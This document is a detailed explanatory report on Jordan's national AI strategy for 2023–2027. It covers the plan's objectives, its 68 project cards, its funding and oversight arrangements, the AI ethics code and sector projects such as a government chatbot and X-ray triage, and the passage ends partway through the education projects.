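# Jordan's Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Plan 2023–2027

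## The strategy's origin, five objectives and responsible bodies

Jordan's Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Plan 2023–2027 is the government's five-year plan for artificial intelligence (AI). The Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship ("the ministry") wrote the plan and supervises it. The first half sets out a vision, five objectives, six numerical targets and the arrangements for oversight. The second half consists of 68 one-page project cards, on which the ministry describes each project and names the bodies that must carry it out. The cards appear only in the final Arabic text, *الاستراتيجية الأردنية للذكاء الاصطناعي والخطة التنفيذية 2023-2027*. The 31-page English version omits them, although its footnotes still refer to them by number.

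### From the 2020 policy to the launch

The strategy builds on a more general document, the Jordanian AI policy of 2020, which the Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship issued as *Jordan Artificial Intelligence policy* (2021). That policy called for a national AI strategy and for a committee, led by the minister, to write it, choose the sectors and oversee the work. Both language versions of the strategy date the cabinet's approval of the policy to 20 December 2022, two months after the cabinet approved the strategy itself. The year is almost certainly a mistake for 2020. A ministry brochure on its project with the Japan International Cooperation Agency (JICA) dates the policy to December 2020.

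The ministry drafted the strategy with the European Union, the UN's Economic and Social Commission for Western Asia (ESCWA) and the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). It also consulted companies, universities, civil society and the security sector, according to the Government of Jordan's *The ministry of digital economy Entrepreneurship presents the draft Jordanian strategy*, the notice that opened the draft to public comment. The notice gives a start date of "8/7/2022", which could mean 8 July or 7 August, and a length of one month, so the consultation ran into August either way.

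The Cabinet then approved the strategy in October. Jordan News, in *Cabinet approves Jordan's AI strategy for 2023–2027*, reported that all ministries and government institutions were to implement the plan. Prime Minister Bisher Al Khasawneh launched it in November at the MENA ICT Forum, a regional technology conference in Sweimeh, according to UNIDO's *Jordan presents its AI Strategy and Implementation Roadmap* (2022).

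### The vision and the five objectives

The strategy's vision is to make Jordan "a regional leader in artificial intelligence" and to create "a unique and attractive technological and entrepreneurial environment" in which AI is effective, supportive and an integral part of the national economy. Five objectives, which UNIDO and others call pillars, follow from this vision.

| Objective | Cards | Projects |
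|---|---|---|
| 1. Build capacity and develop Jordanian skills and expertise in AI | 4–10 | 7 |
| 2. Encourage scientific research and development in AI | 11–15 | 5 |
| 3. Improve the environment for investment and entrepreneurship in AI | 16–24 | 9 |
| 4. Ensure a legislative and regulatory environment that supports the safe use of AI | 25–27 | 3 |
| 5. Apply AI tools to raise the efficiency of the public sector and priority sectors | 28–68 | 41 |

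Cards 1–3 stand outside the objectives. They cover the measurement of the plan itself and of Jordan's readiness for AI.

The first four objectives are meant to create the conditions for AI, which the ministry calls the supporting ecosystem. The fifth is to use AI in twelve sectors, from health and water to cybersecurity, and it accounts for three in five projects. The plan therefore concentrates on public services, more than the vision's language about investment and entrepreneurs would suggest.

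### Where infrastructure and data fit

The strategy includes digital infrastructure as one of seven components in a diagram of the ecosystem, but not as one of its five objectives. The other six components correspond fairly closely to the first four objectives. Infrastructure is often mistakenly listed among the strategy's pillars, which is understandable because it was a pillar of the 2020 policy, alongside governance, law, business and capacity building. In that policy, it covered 5G networks, cloud services and local nodes for exchanging data. UNIDO also wrote at the strategy's launch that the projects would "introduce digital infrastructure".

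The ministry seems to have treated Jordan's infrastructure as largely in place. One of its guiding principles is to use, adapt and improve the infrastructure available in the kingdom, and it counts a scalable digital infrastructure among the country's strengths. On the same page, however, it lists as a weakness a shortage of equipment for handling large data sets and building AI systems. No card provides for general-purpose computing capacity. Card 19 has "enabling infrastructure" in its title, but it concerns rules for importing and exporting technology.

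The subject returns in a separate chapter on data, which the ministry describes as indispensable to AI. There it makes two proposals. The first is a public data authority that would provide data, ease access to it and support decision-making. The second is a national data strategy with four strands:

- data and the economy: uses of data that bring an economic return or save the government money and time
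- data and users: clear ownership and secure sharing
- data and skills: training for public employees
- data and digital technology: communications, cloud resources, and the storage and processing of large data sets

Neither proposal has a project card, so neither has a date, an indicator or a responsible body. Yet the rest of the plan relies on them. In its table of risks, the ministry assigns the problems of missing data and uncooperative data owners to the authority "to be created". Data was still on the agenda in October 2026, when Crown Prince Al Hussein called for a national digital data initiative, as Al-Anbat reported in *ولي العهد يوجه خلال ترؤسه اجتماعا للمجلس الوطني لتكنولوجيا المستقبل لإطلاق مبادرة* (2026).

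### The parts of a project card

All 68 cards follow one template with eight fields. Card 41, on water, is a typical example.

| Field | Content of card 41 |
|---|---|
| Number | 41 |
| Objective or sector | Water (under the fifth objective) |
| Project name | Early detection system for water loss |
| Estimated duration | 2024–2025 |
| Aims | Early detection of losses, necessary repairs and preventive maintenance |
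| Description | AI software takes in supply and consumption figures by area, predicts how much water goes to waste and where, and directs repair crews |
| Outputs, results and key performance indicators | A lower rate of water loss |
| Responsible bodies | Ministry of Water and Irrigation |

The second field is "governance" on cards 1–3, one of the first four objectives on cards 4–27, and a sector on the remaining cards. Durations are mostly given in whole calendar years, without milestones in between.

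Judging a project later depends on the seventh field, which often contains little detail. Card 41 gives neither the current rate of water loss nor the size of the reduction that would count as success. The last field does not always show which body leads a shared project. Card 55, on traffic congestion, has eight entries in this field, including the ministry, the Greater Amman Municipality, several police departments and the telephone companies, but does not identify a lead body.

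None of the 68 cards has a field for cost, source of funds or staff, and none of the descriptions contains a sum of money.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

The draft that went to consultation had 66 cards, which the ministry published separately as *الخطة التنفيذية للاستراتيجية الأردنية للذكاء الاصطناعي 2023-2027*. The final text adds card 19, on technology imports and exports, and card 37, on assessing teachers by their pupils' results. Every draft card has a counterpart in the final text, though those from draft card 19 on have higher numbers there.

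The larger change is in the wording of the applied cards. The draft described the water-loss project in a single line about mapping normal consumption in the network, with no mention of AI. The final version added the prediction software. In at least eleven other applied cards, the draft described an ordinary information system, a timetable or a bus route, and the final version added AI to it. Some of these additions are specific. The public transport card, for example, gained an account of how software would read number plates from camera images and work out the interval between departures. Others do little more than insert the term. The order of these changes suggests that, for a good part of the fifth objective, the ministry started with a list of things public bodies wanted and then looked for ways to use AI in them.

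The main text also changed from the consultation draft, which had the same Arabic title, vision and objectives but no chapters on values or risks. One of the values in the new chapter is that AI should complement the existing workforce, not replace it. The ministry also revised two of the six targets, raising the number of new start-ups and halving the number of trainees. In the list of weaknesses, it changed "bureaucratic" procedures for registering start-ups to "slow" ones and added the lack of any catalogue of public and private data.

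The final strategy also added civil society and professional bodies to its governance chart. The Jordan Design and Development Bureau was not on any of the draft cards but is on ten of the final ones. On card 5, its task is to raise awareness of AI among military and security staff.

### How the plan expects to find its money

Because the cards include no costs, the plan has no total cost figure. The ministry lists eight considerations that guided its choice of applied projects. They include the likelihood of completion, the effect on citizens' daily lives and the availability of data, but not cost.

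The strategy intends funding to come from the state budget and foreign support. The ministry recommends that the government allocate money for AI applications every year. Approaching donors for the necessary funds is one of the standing tasks in the governance chapter, and the final text, unlike the draft, specifies that this should happen through the ministry. If domestic funding proves weak, grants and external finance are to fill the gap, with the Ministry of Planning and International Cooperation in charge.

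The ministry had reason to plan for that case, since it lists limited government funding for information technology among the threats to the strategy. It rates a lack of finance as a high risk that would disrupt many important projects. It also sensibly advises including the cost of extracting and preparing data in each project's budget, but the plan contains no project budgets.

JICA's project with the ministry is one example of donor support. It was scheduled to run from November 2022 to January 2026, ending almost two years before the strategy does. The JICA brochure describes small trials, or proofs of concept, in which a ministry that stands to benefit works with a professor, students and a private company chosen by open tender. This arrangement can pay for trials of selected ideas, but it is not a budget for the strategy's 68 projects.

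### Who supervises the plan

On paper, the cabinet oversees the strategy through the National Council for Entrepreneurship, which it formed in January 2022. The council monitors implementation at the national level, sends periodic reports to the cabinet, and reviews and updates the strategy with the relevant bodies.

A new unit inside the ministry handles the daily work. It supervises all the projects directly, reports on their progress to the council and keeps in touch with donors. The council is responsible for forming a steering committee, which gives direction and advice. Its members come from government bodies, companies and universities.

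The 2020 policy called for a single committee under the minister to both write and oversee the strategy. The strategy instead divides those duties among a council, a unit and a committee, which leaves some doubt about who can compel a slow ministry to act. None of the three has a stated power to impose sanctions or reassign a project. The ministry also supervises work it is partly responsible for, since it is among the responsible bodies on 31 of the 68 cards.

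The JICA brochure describes this arrangement somewhat differently. Its timetable has a secretariat starting in February 2023 and the steering committee in March. The minister designates the committee's members, and the committee's first role is "to supervise the implementation" of the strategy, whereas the strategy itself gives the committee only a guiding and advisory role. The committee also proposes measures to strengthen the ecosystem and selects the proofs of concept. The reporting line still leads to the entrepreneurship council, but the brochure's diagram shows two reporting intervals, about every three months and every six to twelve months, while the strategy specifies only "periodic" reports.

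The two accounts are compatible if the committee's supervision is limited to expert review. If it goes further, experts chosen by the minister are supervising a plan that the minister's own staff largely run, and the entrepreneurship council is the only outside check below the cabinet.

The National Council for Future Technology, a newer body, now sits above or beside this chain. Ammon News' *Crown Prince at vanguard of national scheme to shape technological future* (2026) calls it an "all-encompassing entity" for the country's technology policy. In October 2026, the Crown Prince chaired a meeting at which he gave the council the task of launching the data initiative. This task is close to the role that the strategy had reserved for its data authority, and assigning it to the council places at least part of the direction of AI policy in a body that the strategy does not mention.

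It is unclear whether the cabinet has formally moved supervision of the strategy to the new council. The plan remains the point of reference. In November 2026, Lubna Hanna Ammari's *Crown Prince's Estonia visit highlights AI's role in shaping Jordan's future* still cited the strategy and its 68 projects as the steps Jordan had taken. The old chain of supervision is probably still formally in place, while political attention has shifted to the Crown Prince's council, which has far more authority to make ministries cooperate than a unit inside one of them.

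## Projects for measurement, skills, research, investment and regulation

Cards 1–27 cover the projects meant to prepare Jordan for AI. The table gives the body named first on each card, which is not necessarily the lead. The last column separates activity indicators, which count what the responsible bodies do or produce and how many people they reach, from result indicators, which measure what changes afterwards.

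| Card | Project | Dates | First-named body | Indicator | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated tracking of the strategy | Yearly from launch | The ministry | Share of the plan completed | Activity |
| 2 | Study of how far AI has spread | Start and end of plan | The ministry | Spread of AI and its effect on growth | Result |
| 3 | Readiness of public bodies | 2022 | The ministry | Assessments and strategies for 20 bodies | Activity |
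| 4 | Public awareness of AI and data | 2023–2024 | The ministry | Campaigns | Activity |
| 5 | Awareness among public employees | 2023–2024 | The ministry | Employees reached (3,000 a year); rise in awareness | Both |
| 6 | School computing curricula | 2023–2025 | The ministry | New curricula for grades 7–12 | Activity |
| 7 | University programmes | 2025–2026 | Higher Education Ministry | New programmes; universities with an AI course for all students | Activity |
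| 8 | Vocational programmes | 2025–2026 | Vocational Training Corporation | Programmes designed (3) | Activity |
| 9 | Occupational standards | 2023–2024 | Vocational skills commission | Standard for AI occupations | Activity |
| 10 | Retraining of recent graduates | 2023–2027 | The ministry | People who finish (150 a year) | Activity |
| 11 | Database of researchers | 2025–2027 | National Centre for Innovation | Researchers included | Activity |
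| 12 | Training for researchers | 2024–2026 | National Centre for Research and Development | Workshops; participants; rise in awareness; research projects | Both |
| 13 | Research centres | 2026–2027 | Higher Education Ministry | Centres created | Activity |
| 14 | More support for AI research | 2024–2025 | Scientific Research Support Fund | Projects supported each year | Activity |
| 15 | Awards for researchers | 2025–2026 | Higher Education Ministry | Researchers honoured | Activity |
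| 16 | Standards for classifying companies | 2024–2025 | Industry and Trade Ministry | Standards written | Activity |
| 17 | Explaining the classes to companies | 2026–2027 | Industry and Trade Ministry | To be decided | None yet |
| 18 | Tax relief and incentives | 2026–2027 | Industry and Trade Ministry | Measures put in place | Activity |
| 19 | Technology imports and exports | 2024–2026 | Telecommunications regulator | Standards and instructions issued | Activity |
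| 20 | Knowledge Stations as incubators | 2023–2027 | The ministry | Stations activated | Activity |
| 21 | Incentive package | 2024–2025 | The ministry | Companies that benefit | Activity |
| 22 | Innovation lab | 2026–2027 | The ministry | Users; applied projects | Both |
| 23 | Training for AI entrepreneurs | 2024–2025 | The ministry | Entrepreneurs who finish | Activity |
| 24 | Annual hackathon | 2025–2026 | The ministry | Events; participants; applied projects | Both |
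| 25 | Awareness of the Code of Ethics | 2023–2024 | The ministry | Campaigns and workshops | Activity |
| 26 | Monitoring of ethics compliance | 2025–2026 | The ministry | System built and running | Activity |
| 27 | Review of legislation | 2025–2026 | The ministry | Laws reviewed; laws updated | Both |

Twenty of the 27 projects have only activity indicators, and just four indicators include a target number. Activity indicators are practical because a ministry controls how many workshops it runs but not how many companies grow. But they also let a ministry complete most of these projects without finding out whether graduates found work or anyone used the research.

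### Measuring progress and the spread of AI

Card 1 provides for software that tracks every project and produces regular electronic reports. Jordan News' *15 Government AI Projects Completed* says the ministry sent a progress report to the Prime Ministry two years after the launch, but it is unclear whether the software exists or staff compiled the figures by hand.

The ministry plans to carry out the more ambitious study on card 2 twice, first to set a baseline and again at the end of the strategy to measure the change. It would count graduates in AI-related subjects, companies that use AI tools, entrepreneurs with AI ideas, researchers, papers and patents. It would also estimate AI's contribution to gross domestic product (GDP) by surveying public and private projects that depend on AI for their success, putting a value on each and calculating their combined effect on the economy.

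The count is feasible, and the strategy's final Arabic text already contains part of it: 584 AI researchers, 897 papers between 2017 and 2022, and more than 75 companies. The GDP estimate is much harder because it requires deciding which projects depend on AI and separating the value AI added from each project's total value. A slightly different definition in the second survey could easily change the estimate by more than any real growth. The ministry seems to recognise the difficulty, since the card refers only to an "attempt" to measure AI's share of GDP.

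The strategy's target for researchers and publications also depends on this baseline. Slides from December 2025 by Lama Arabiyat, who directs AI and advanced technologies at the ministry, state that 19% of start-ups in information and communications technology specialise in AI, one figure of the kind card 2 requires, but do not include a GDP share.

Microsoft estimates that 27% of working-age people in Jordan used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 16.3% worldwide, as reported in the Government of Jordan's *Jordan Ranks Third in the Arab World and 29th Globally*. This is good evidence that AI tools have spread among individuals, but it is little help in estimating what Jordanian organisations produce with them.

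### The readiness assessment of public bodies

Card 3 was already under way when the cabinet approved the strategy. The ministry began the assessment with JICA in April 2022, with the aim of giving each public body its own AI strategy and work plan. The card proposed 20 bodies, and the ministry assessed 18. The Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship's *Starting the second phase of the project “Readiness Assessment for Jordanian Institutions* lists six criteria:

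- skills
- data readiness
- digital infrastructure for AI
- procedures and policies
- analytics
- integration

The announcement does not define the last two. Integration probably refers to how well a body's processes fit together, which the card lists among the subjects of study.

The work covered nine bodies in each of two phases. The first phase covered the ministries of agriculture, water, interior, energy and labour, the Civil Service Bureau, the energy and land transport regulators, and the Aqaba Special Economic Zone Authority. Arabiyat's list of all 18 bodies shows that the second covered the ministries of education, health, finance, investment, planning, industry and trade, and digital economy, along with the telecommunications regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre.

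Each body in the first phase received a report on its gaps and a five-year road map of projects. By the end of the second phase, the ministry had 18 reports and 18 internal AI teams, and more than 3,000 employees had attended 45 workshops, according to Jordan News' *National project evaluates readiness of public sector institutions for AI*. The road maps propose over 400 projects, by Arabiyat's count. That is an average of about 22 per body and almost six times the number in the national plan.

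These figures mostly describe the work of the assessment, not its findings. Neither the announcements nor the slides give a readiness score for any of the 18 bodies, so an outsider cannot tell which are ready or repeat the test later to check for improvement. The only result they give is a 26% rise in awareness among employees. The ministry first reported this rise for the nine bodies in the first phase, when 2,091 people had taken part. Arabiyat gives the same figure for the whole project, but it may describe only the first phase.

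The ministry said it aimed to publish the findings, partly to attract money for the recommended projects. In December 2023, then-minister Ahmad Hanandeh said work on the priority projects had begun, according to Nayrouz News Agency's *'Steady' steps launched to improve Jordan's AI readiness, says Hanandeh*. He was also considering a further round with other public bodies, which DataGuidance's *Jordan* also reported. Two years later, Arabiyat's list still had the original 18, which suggests the further round had not taken place.

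### Skills, from school to retraining

The seven skills projects are for people at different stages of education and work. Two of them, cards 4 and 5, are awareness campaigns for the public and for government employees. The other five concern formal education and training.

Under card 6, the ministry, the Education Ministry and the national curriculum centre are to add specialised AI units to computing and digital skills courses in grades 7–12. Pupils are to learn the basic concepts, common applications, the importance of data and the main points of the National AI Code of Ethics. The project is complete once the curricula exist. The card includes no teacher training, which is a serious omission because few of the teachers are likely to have studied AI.

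Under Card 7, universities are to create AI degrees at bachelor's and postgraduate level, and an AI course, compulsory or elective, for students of every subject. The general course is probably more important, because the degrees were spreading anyway. The ministry counted 20 universities with AI programmes in 2022, three years before the project's start date, and Arabiyat counted 27 in December 2025.

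The number of degrees is also a weak measure of how well graduates are prepared for AI work. The ministry rated a mismatch between graduates' abilities and the needs of AI work as a high risk that could increase unemployment, and it criticised university programmes for neglecting practical work. Jordan could meet the indicator on card 7 by opening more programmes with the same fault.

Card 10 addresses the mismatch more directly. It would have the ministry retrain 150 recent IT graduates each year, or 750 over the plan's five years. They would learn the basics of AI and data science and how to apply them in different fields, so that they can compete for jobs in the region and abroad. The programme is small compared with the roughly 3,000 students already taking AI courses in 2022. The share of trainees who find relevant work within a year would be a better indicator than the number who finish,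 and would cost little to collect.

The occupational standards on card 9, which are to set out the skills that an AI job requires, should come before the new courses. They were scheduled for 2023–2024, so they would have been available for designing the three vocational programmes on card 8, which are for people who have finished secondary school. But the retraining programme starts in the same year as the standards, so it cannot have followed them from the beginning.

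The most favourable outside evidence on skills comes from the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares 135 countries and jurisdictions. Jordan ranked 20th for labour and skills, scoring 61.91 against a regional average of 34.73, according to Jordan News' *Jordan Ranks Second Regionally and 49th Globally in the Responsible AI Index*. The ranking reflects the country's training programmes in general, so it does not measure how much any of these seven projects contributed.

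### Research

The five projects in cards 11–15 are mainly meant to direct Jordanian researchers towards national problems. The ministry had found that researchers rarely cooperate with the sectors that might use their work, and that no central government body oversees AI research and development. The projects address the lack of cooperation but do not create a central oversight body.

Card 12 consists of six workshops a year on how to produce applied research, find funding at home and abroad, and connect finished work to the needs of a sector. It has the best set of indicators in the group, including testing participants before and after each workshop. Card 11 is a database of researchers and their fields that companies and public bodies could use to find experts. Card 15 offers incentives to researchers who propose new solutions to national problems.

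To increase funding under card 14, the ministry wants existing research funds to give a larger share of their money to AI and data. Unless the funds grow, other subjects will receive less, which the card does not mention.

The research centres on card 13 are the largest commitment but have one of the shortest descriptions. Universities and research institutions are to set up "a group" of centres for AI and data, but the ministry does not specify how many or where. The centres are due in 2026–2027, but the project to increase research support ends in 2025, just before they would need money to recruit and buy equipment.

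None of the five indicators counts publications or patents, or tracks whether anyone adopted the research. Card 2 would cover publications and patents, but only at the start and end of the strategy.

### Company classification and the incentives that depend on it

Cards 16, 17 and 18 form a sequence. In 2024–2025, the Industry and Trade Ministry and five other public bodies, including the tax and customs authorities, were to write standards for classifying organisations that work in AI. In 2026–2027, officials were to explain to companies how the classes work and how to move up, and the government was to introduce tax relief, investment incentives and priority in public tenders, all according to a company's class.

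The later steps all depend on the standards. If these are finished a year late, at the end of 2026, only one year will remain to explain the classes, classify companies and introduce the incentives. A two-year delay would leave no time within the plan. Even the original schedule is tight, because some officials would be explaining to companies how to qualify for benefits that others were still designing. A company deciding whether to stay in Jordan could not have included the benefits in its plans before 2026.

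A delay would also affect card 21, a package of incentives for 2024–2025 intended to keep AI companies from moving to competing markets. It includes tax relief and places on two programmes run by the ministry, one for youth, technology and jobs and the other called Hafez ("incentive"). Without the classes, the ministry would need another rule for deciding which companies count as AI companies.

Classifying the companies is not simple, because the 75 in the ministry's count range from training providers to developers of language software. The card does not state whether the classes would reflect size, technical ability or something else. If they depend heavily on size, priority in tenders would mainly help established companies, whereas a start-up policy needs to help new ones.

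It is unclear whether the standards now exist. They do not appear in the ministry's annual plan for 2025, but the Industry and Trade Ministry is listed first on the card and could have done the work. The annual plan includes general support for entrepreneurs, such as six months of incubation for 100 ideas from a 2024 hackathon, paid internships for 250 people in start-ups, and help for 100 growing companies. AI companies may benefit, but none of these programmes requires a business to work in AI.

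### The innovation lab and other support for entrepreneurs

The innovation lab on card 22 is meant to turn research ideas into working products. It could be a group of laboratories or an online service. The ministry would sign agreements with the owners of useful data, following set procedures, and then place the data in a test environment. Entrepreneurs could use it there with specialised tools to build and test a business model. The lab would also connect entrepreneurs with public bodies, companies and universities.

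The lab is one of the better designs among the 27 cards because it addresses a specific obstacle: small companies usually cannot obtain government data on their own. But its success depends on the data owners, and the plan has no project for the proposed data authority. The lab also starts late, in 2026. Card 23 trains entrepreneurs in AI, company registration and the relevant laws in 2024–2025, and the hackathons on card 24 begin in 2025. Someone trained in 2024 might wait two years for a place to test an idea.

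Under Card 20, the ministry plans to extend support beyond the capital by turning its existing Knowledge Stations into AI incubators and accelerators covering every governorate. The indicator counts the stations that the ministry has activated or improved, whether or not they produce any companies.

Under card 19, on technology trade, the responsible bodies are to survey the AI services Jordan imports and exports, write standards for them, and decide which authorities manage the trade. The stated purpose is to help companies and public institutions obtain suitable technology. Since the security agencies are among the partners, the standards could also restrict what these companies and institutions buy. The card does not specify how officials would balance access to technology against such restrictions.

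### What the National AI Code of Ethics requires

The cabinet approved the Code in August 2022, two months before the strategy. It applies to individuals and organisations that develop, use, operate or invest in AI, inside or outside Jordan. The Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship's *The National Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2022) sets out eight principles:

- **Humanity and society:** People should have a right to human intervention in AI decisions, and nobody should use AI to manipulate or mislead them.
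- **Inclusiveness and justice:** Developers should prevent bias in data and design, and AI should be affordable and open to marginalised groups and people with disabilities.
- **Privacy and data:** Those who handle data must obey the relevant laws and must not track people in ways that violate their private lives.
- **The other five principles:** These are transparency, responsibility and accountability, reliability, integrity and the avoidance of fakery, and environmental sustainability.

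Separate chapters deal with virtual worlds and the ethics of AI research.

The Code's legal force is uncertain. In the Code's introduction, the ministry describes an ethical framework that guides people's conduct "without coercion" and can have more influence than law. But TRENDS MENA's *Jordan approves charter for artificial intelligence ethics* reported that the cabinet sent the Code to all ministries and public institutions "for compliance". The strategy only encourages companies to follow the Code. Card 25 consists of media campaigns and workshops to explain it and persuade organisations to adopt it.

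Elsewhere in the strategy, the ministry relies on the Code much more heavily. The Code is part of the planned response to inaccurate data, public distrust and harmful misuse of AI. The ministry rates misuse as a high risk and is supposed to respond by enforcing the Code. It can instruct public bodies to comply, but because the Code's principles are voluntary, it has little power over a private company that refuses.

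### Monitoring compliance and reviewing the law

Card 26 is meant to fill part of this gap with a system for monitoring compliance in the public and private sectors. Its description adds almost nothing to the title and does not explain who would report to the ministry, what evidence they would provide, or what would happen to an organisation that broke the rules. The ministry would also be checking its own use of AI. The indicator requires only a working system, so the project could count as complete before the system had examined any cases.

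Under card 27, the ministry and other bodies review the laws that affect AI, identify where they overlap, produce a road map of the most important amendments and then update the laws "if necessary". The number of laws updated is a real result, but it doesn't show how much each amendment matters, and one well-chosen amendment could matter more than several minor ones.

Both projects are scheduled for 2025–2026, but neither is in the ministry's annual plan for 2025. Most of that year's legal work concerned personal data. The data protection law, Law No. 24 of 2023, took effect after the ministry wrote the strategy, but in July 2025 the ministry was still planning many of the detailed rules, including those on consent, individual rights, security, disclosure and licensing. It was also preparing guides to reporting data breaches and assessing privacy risks. A twinning project with the European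 Union provides experts to support the ministry's work on AI and data protection.

Jordan does not appear to have a general AI law. In June 2026, an opinion article on the news site Jo24 called the legal position a gap that must be closed. The technology expert Wasfi Al-Safadi said in Jordan News' *Experts Urge Jordan to Update National AI Strategy* that the binding framework introduced in 2025 applies only to banking. A narrower government circular of July 2026 forbids public bodies, universities and government-owned companies to use AI in ways that compromise national emblems, flags and official seals, according to Ammon News' *Gov't bans use of AI in national emblems, symbols* (2026).

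The Global Index on Responsible AI shows the same imbalance. Jordan ranked only 75th for the conditions that enable responsible AI. It scored zero for public disclosure of the algorithms that government uses, although the government had told every public body to follow a code that includes transparency among its principles. Al-Safadi also pointed to the lack of binding rules to protect children. A register of the AI systems that public bodies use would be a sensible first task for card 26, since the ministry cannot monitor systems it does not know about.

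## Projects that apply AI in government and twelve priority sectors

The remaining 41 cards fall under the fifth objective, the use of AI in public services and priority sectors.

### How the ministry chose the projects

In the final Arabic text, the ministry lists eight considerations behind its choice:

- The necessary data exist and are good enough, or staff can collect them during the project.
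- The sector and its employees want the project and see it as an important need.
- The public bodies involved are likely to cooperate.
- The project fits national strategic goals and the UN Sustainable Development Goals.
- Specialists can define the sector's problems precisely.
- The project fits the Economic Modernisation Vision, the government's programme for 2022–2033.
- The responsible bodies are likely to finish it.
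- It improves citizens' daily lives and helps solve a priority problem in the sector.

The ministry gives no weights or scores, so it is hard to tell why it chose some ideas over others. Several of the considerations favour projects that public bodies already wanted, and none is about whether AI would solve the problem better than a simpler tool.

A project can also meet the data requirement before its data exist. Under card 39, for example, software is to estimate how much fuel is held at private filling stations that have no sensors. Card 50 may require new cameras at the country's 25 public transport terminals.

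### The 41 cards by sector

As in the earlier table, the last column gives the body named first on each card.

| Sector | Card | Project | Dates | First-named body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital government | 28 | Nearest government service | 2025–2026 | The ministry |
| Digital government | 29 | Better user experience on Sanad | 2023 | The ministry |
| Digital government | 30 | Reminders about official paperwork | 2024–2025 | The ministry |
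| Digital government | 31 | Sanad chatbot | 2025–2026 | The ministry |
| Digital government | 32 | Vaccination reminders | 2024–2025 | The ministry |
| Health | 33 | Nearest alternative site for CT and MRI scans | 2024 | Health Ministry |
| Health | 34 | Classifying cases from X-rays | 2025 | Health Ministry |
| Health | 35 | Emergency queues | 2025 | Health Ministry |
| Education | 36 | Enrolment forecasts | 2024–2025 | Education Ministry |
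| Education | 37 | Assessing teachers by pupils' results | 2024–2026 | Education Ministry |
| Energy | 38 | Electricity load forecasting | 2025–2027 | Energy Ministry |
| Energy | 39 | Fuel stocks and consumption | 2025–2027 | Energy Ministry |
| Energy | 40 | National energy information system | 2025–2027 | Energy regulator |
| Water | 41 | Early detection of water loss | 2024–2025 | Water Ministry |
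| Water | 42 | Water budget for the coming year | 2024–2026 | Water Ministry |
| Water | 43 | Tracking of customer services | 2023–2024 | Water Ministry |
| Water | 44 | Water quality monitoring | 2023–2024 | Water Ministry |
| Agriculture | 45 | Early warnings for farmers | 2023–2024 | Agriculture Ministry |
| Agriculture | 46 | Automated farming advice | 2025–2026 | Agriculture Ministry |
| Agriculture | 47 | Best time to press olives | 2025–2026 | Agriculture Ministry |
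| Agriculture | 48 | Soil fertility survey by drone | 2023–2026 | Agriculture Ministry |
| Labour | 49 | Unemployment forecasts | 2023 | The ministry |
| Transport | 50 | Frequency of public transport | 2026–2027 | Land transport regulator |
| Communications | 51 | Radio spectrum management | 2023–2025 | Telecommunications regulator |
| Communications | 52 | Planning of field inspections | 2023–2025 | Telecommunications regulator |
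| Communications | 53 | Analysis of network performance | 2023–2027 | Telecommunications regulator |
| Smart cities | 54 | Response to accidents | 2024–2025 | The ministry |
| Smart cities | 55 | Traffic congestion | 2024–2025 | The ministry |
| Smart cities | 56 | Feeder routes for rapid buses | 2024–2025 | Greater Amman Municipality |
| Smart cities | 57 | Kerbside parking | 2024–2027 | Greater Amman Municipality |
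| Smart cities | 58 | Shared rides | 2024–2027 | Greater Amman Municipality |
| Smart cities | 59 | Walking and cycling routes | 2024–2027 | Greater Amman Municipality |
| Smart cities | 60 | Traffic control platform | 2024–2027 | Greater Amman Municipality |
| Smart cities | 61 | Street lighting | 2024–2027 | Greater Amman Municipality |
| Smart cities | 62 | Electric-car charging | 2024–2027 | Greater Amman Municipality |
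| Smart cities | 63 | Flood warnings | 2024–2027 | Greater Amman Municipality |
| Smart cities | 64 | Road maintenance | 2024–2027 | Greater Amman Municipality |
| Cybersecurity | 65 | Detecting attacks from system logs | 2023–2024 | National Cyber Security Centre |
| Finance | 66 | Taxpayer's journey and risk-based audits | 2023 | Income and Sales Tax Department |
| Finance | 67 | Tax revenue system | 2023–2025 | Income and Sales Tax Department |
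| Finance | 68 | Electronic invoicing | 2023–2025 | Income and Sales Tax Department |

Smart cities account for 11 of the applied projects, more than a quarter of the total. Amman's municipality is the only body responsible for nine of them, and no other city has a project card of its own. Eight of the nine are dated 2024–2027, which suggests that the ministry assigned them a common period without planning the order of work.

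### The Sanad chatbot

Sanad is the government's app and website for digital services. Under card 31, the ministry would add a text or voice assistant that answers questions using the National Unified Registry, a central register of personal data. The assistant would also direct people to the right service, fill in their registered details and improve its answers by learning from use.

An assistant that gives only general guidance would need little more than an accurate, current list of services. If it uses personal records, it must also verify the user's identity, or it could disclose one person's details to another. It could also copy an outdated address from the register into an official application. The indicators measure the number of users and the "rate of benefit", but not how many answers are correct.

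The project was due in 2025–2026. According to Jordan News' *Move to Launch Smart Chatbot to Guide Citizens on Digital Services*, the ministry was still seeking to develop a chatbot under its digital transformation plan for 2026–2028. The newer version would also carry out some services on a citizen's behalf, so a mistake could result in a wrong transaction rather than just a wrong answer.

### X-rays and emergency queues

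The X-ray project on card 34 is meant to reduce unnecessary referrals for CT and MRI scans so that patients who need them can get them in time. Developers would train a model to recognise specific diseases in ordinary X-rays. They would need a large set of images with confirmed diagnoses, but hospitals have follow-up scans mainly for patients whom doctors thought they should refer. A model trained on those patients could perform poorly on everyone else. The most serious error would be a missed disease, because the patient might then not get the scan that would have revealed it.

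The ministry recognises this risk and limits the project to studying the models' accuracy and sensitivity (the share of real cases they detect) before anyone uses them. Card 33, on finding another site for a scan, has the same restriction. These are among the most careful designs in the plan, but they mean that finishing either project would not put a tool in any hospital.

Under Card 35, on emergency queues, the Health Ministry and Hakeem, a health technology company, would first test AI models, then try them at selected sites and, if they work, introduce them everywhere. The system needs records of arrivals, the severity of each case and the staff on duty.

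The card's stated aim is to rank patients by medical priority, but its description is mostly about a different task, predicting how long they will wait. Ranking needs much stricter testing than predicting waits because a mistake could delay care for someone in danger rather than merely annoy a patient. It also needs a nurse or doctor who can overrule it.

### Forecasting dropout and judging teachers

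Card 36 would combine civil registration data with school records to predict how many pupils will enrol in each area. This is a sensible use of data the state already holds, as long as families' registered addresses are correct. The ministry has reason to doubt this, since under card 28 an app would detect where people live and advise them to update their addresses.

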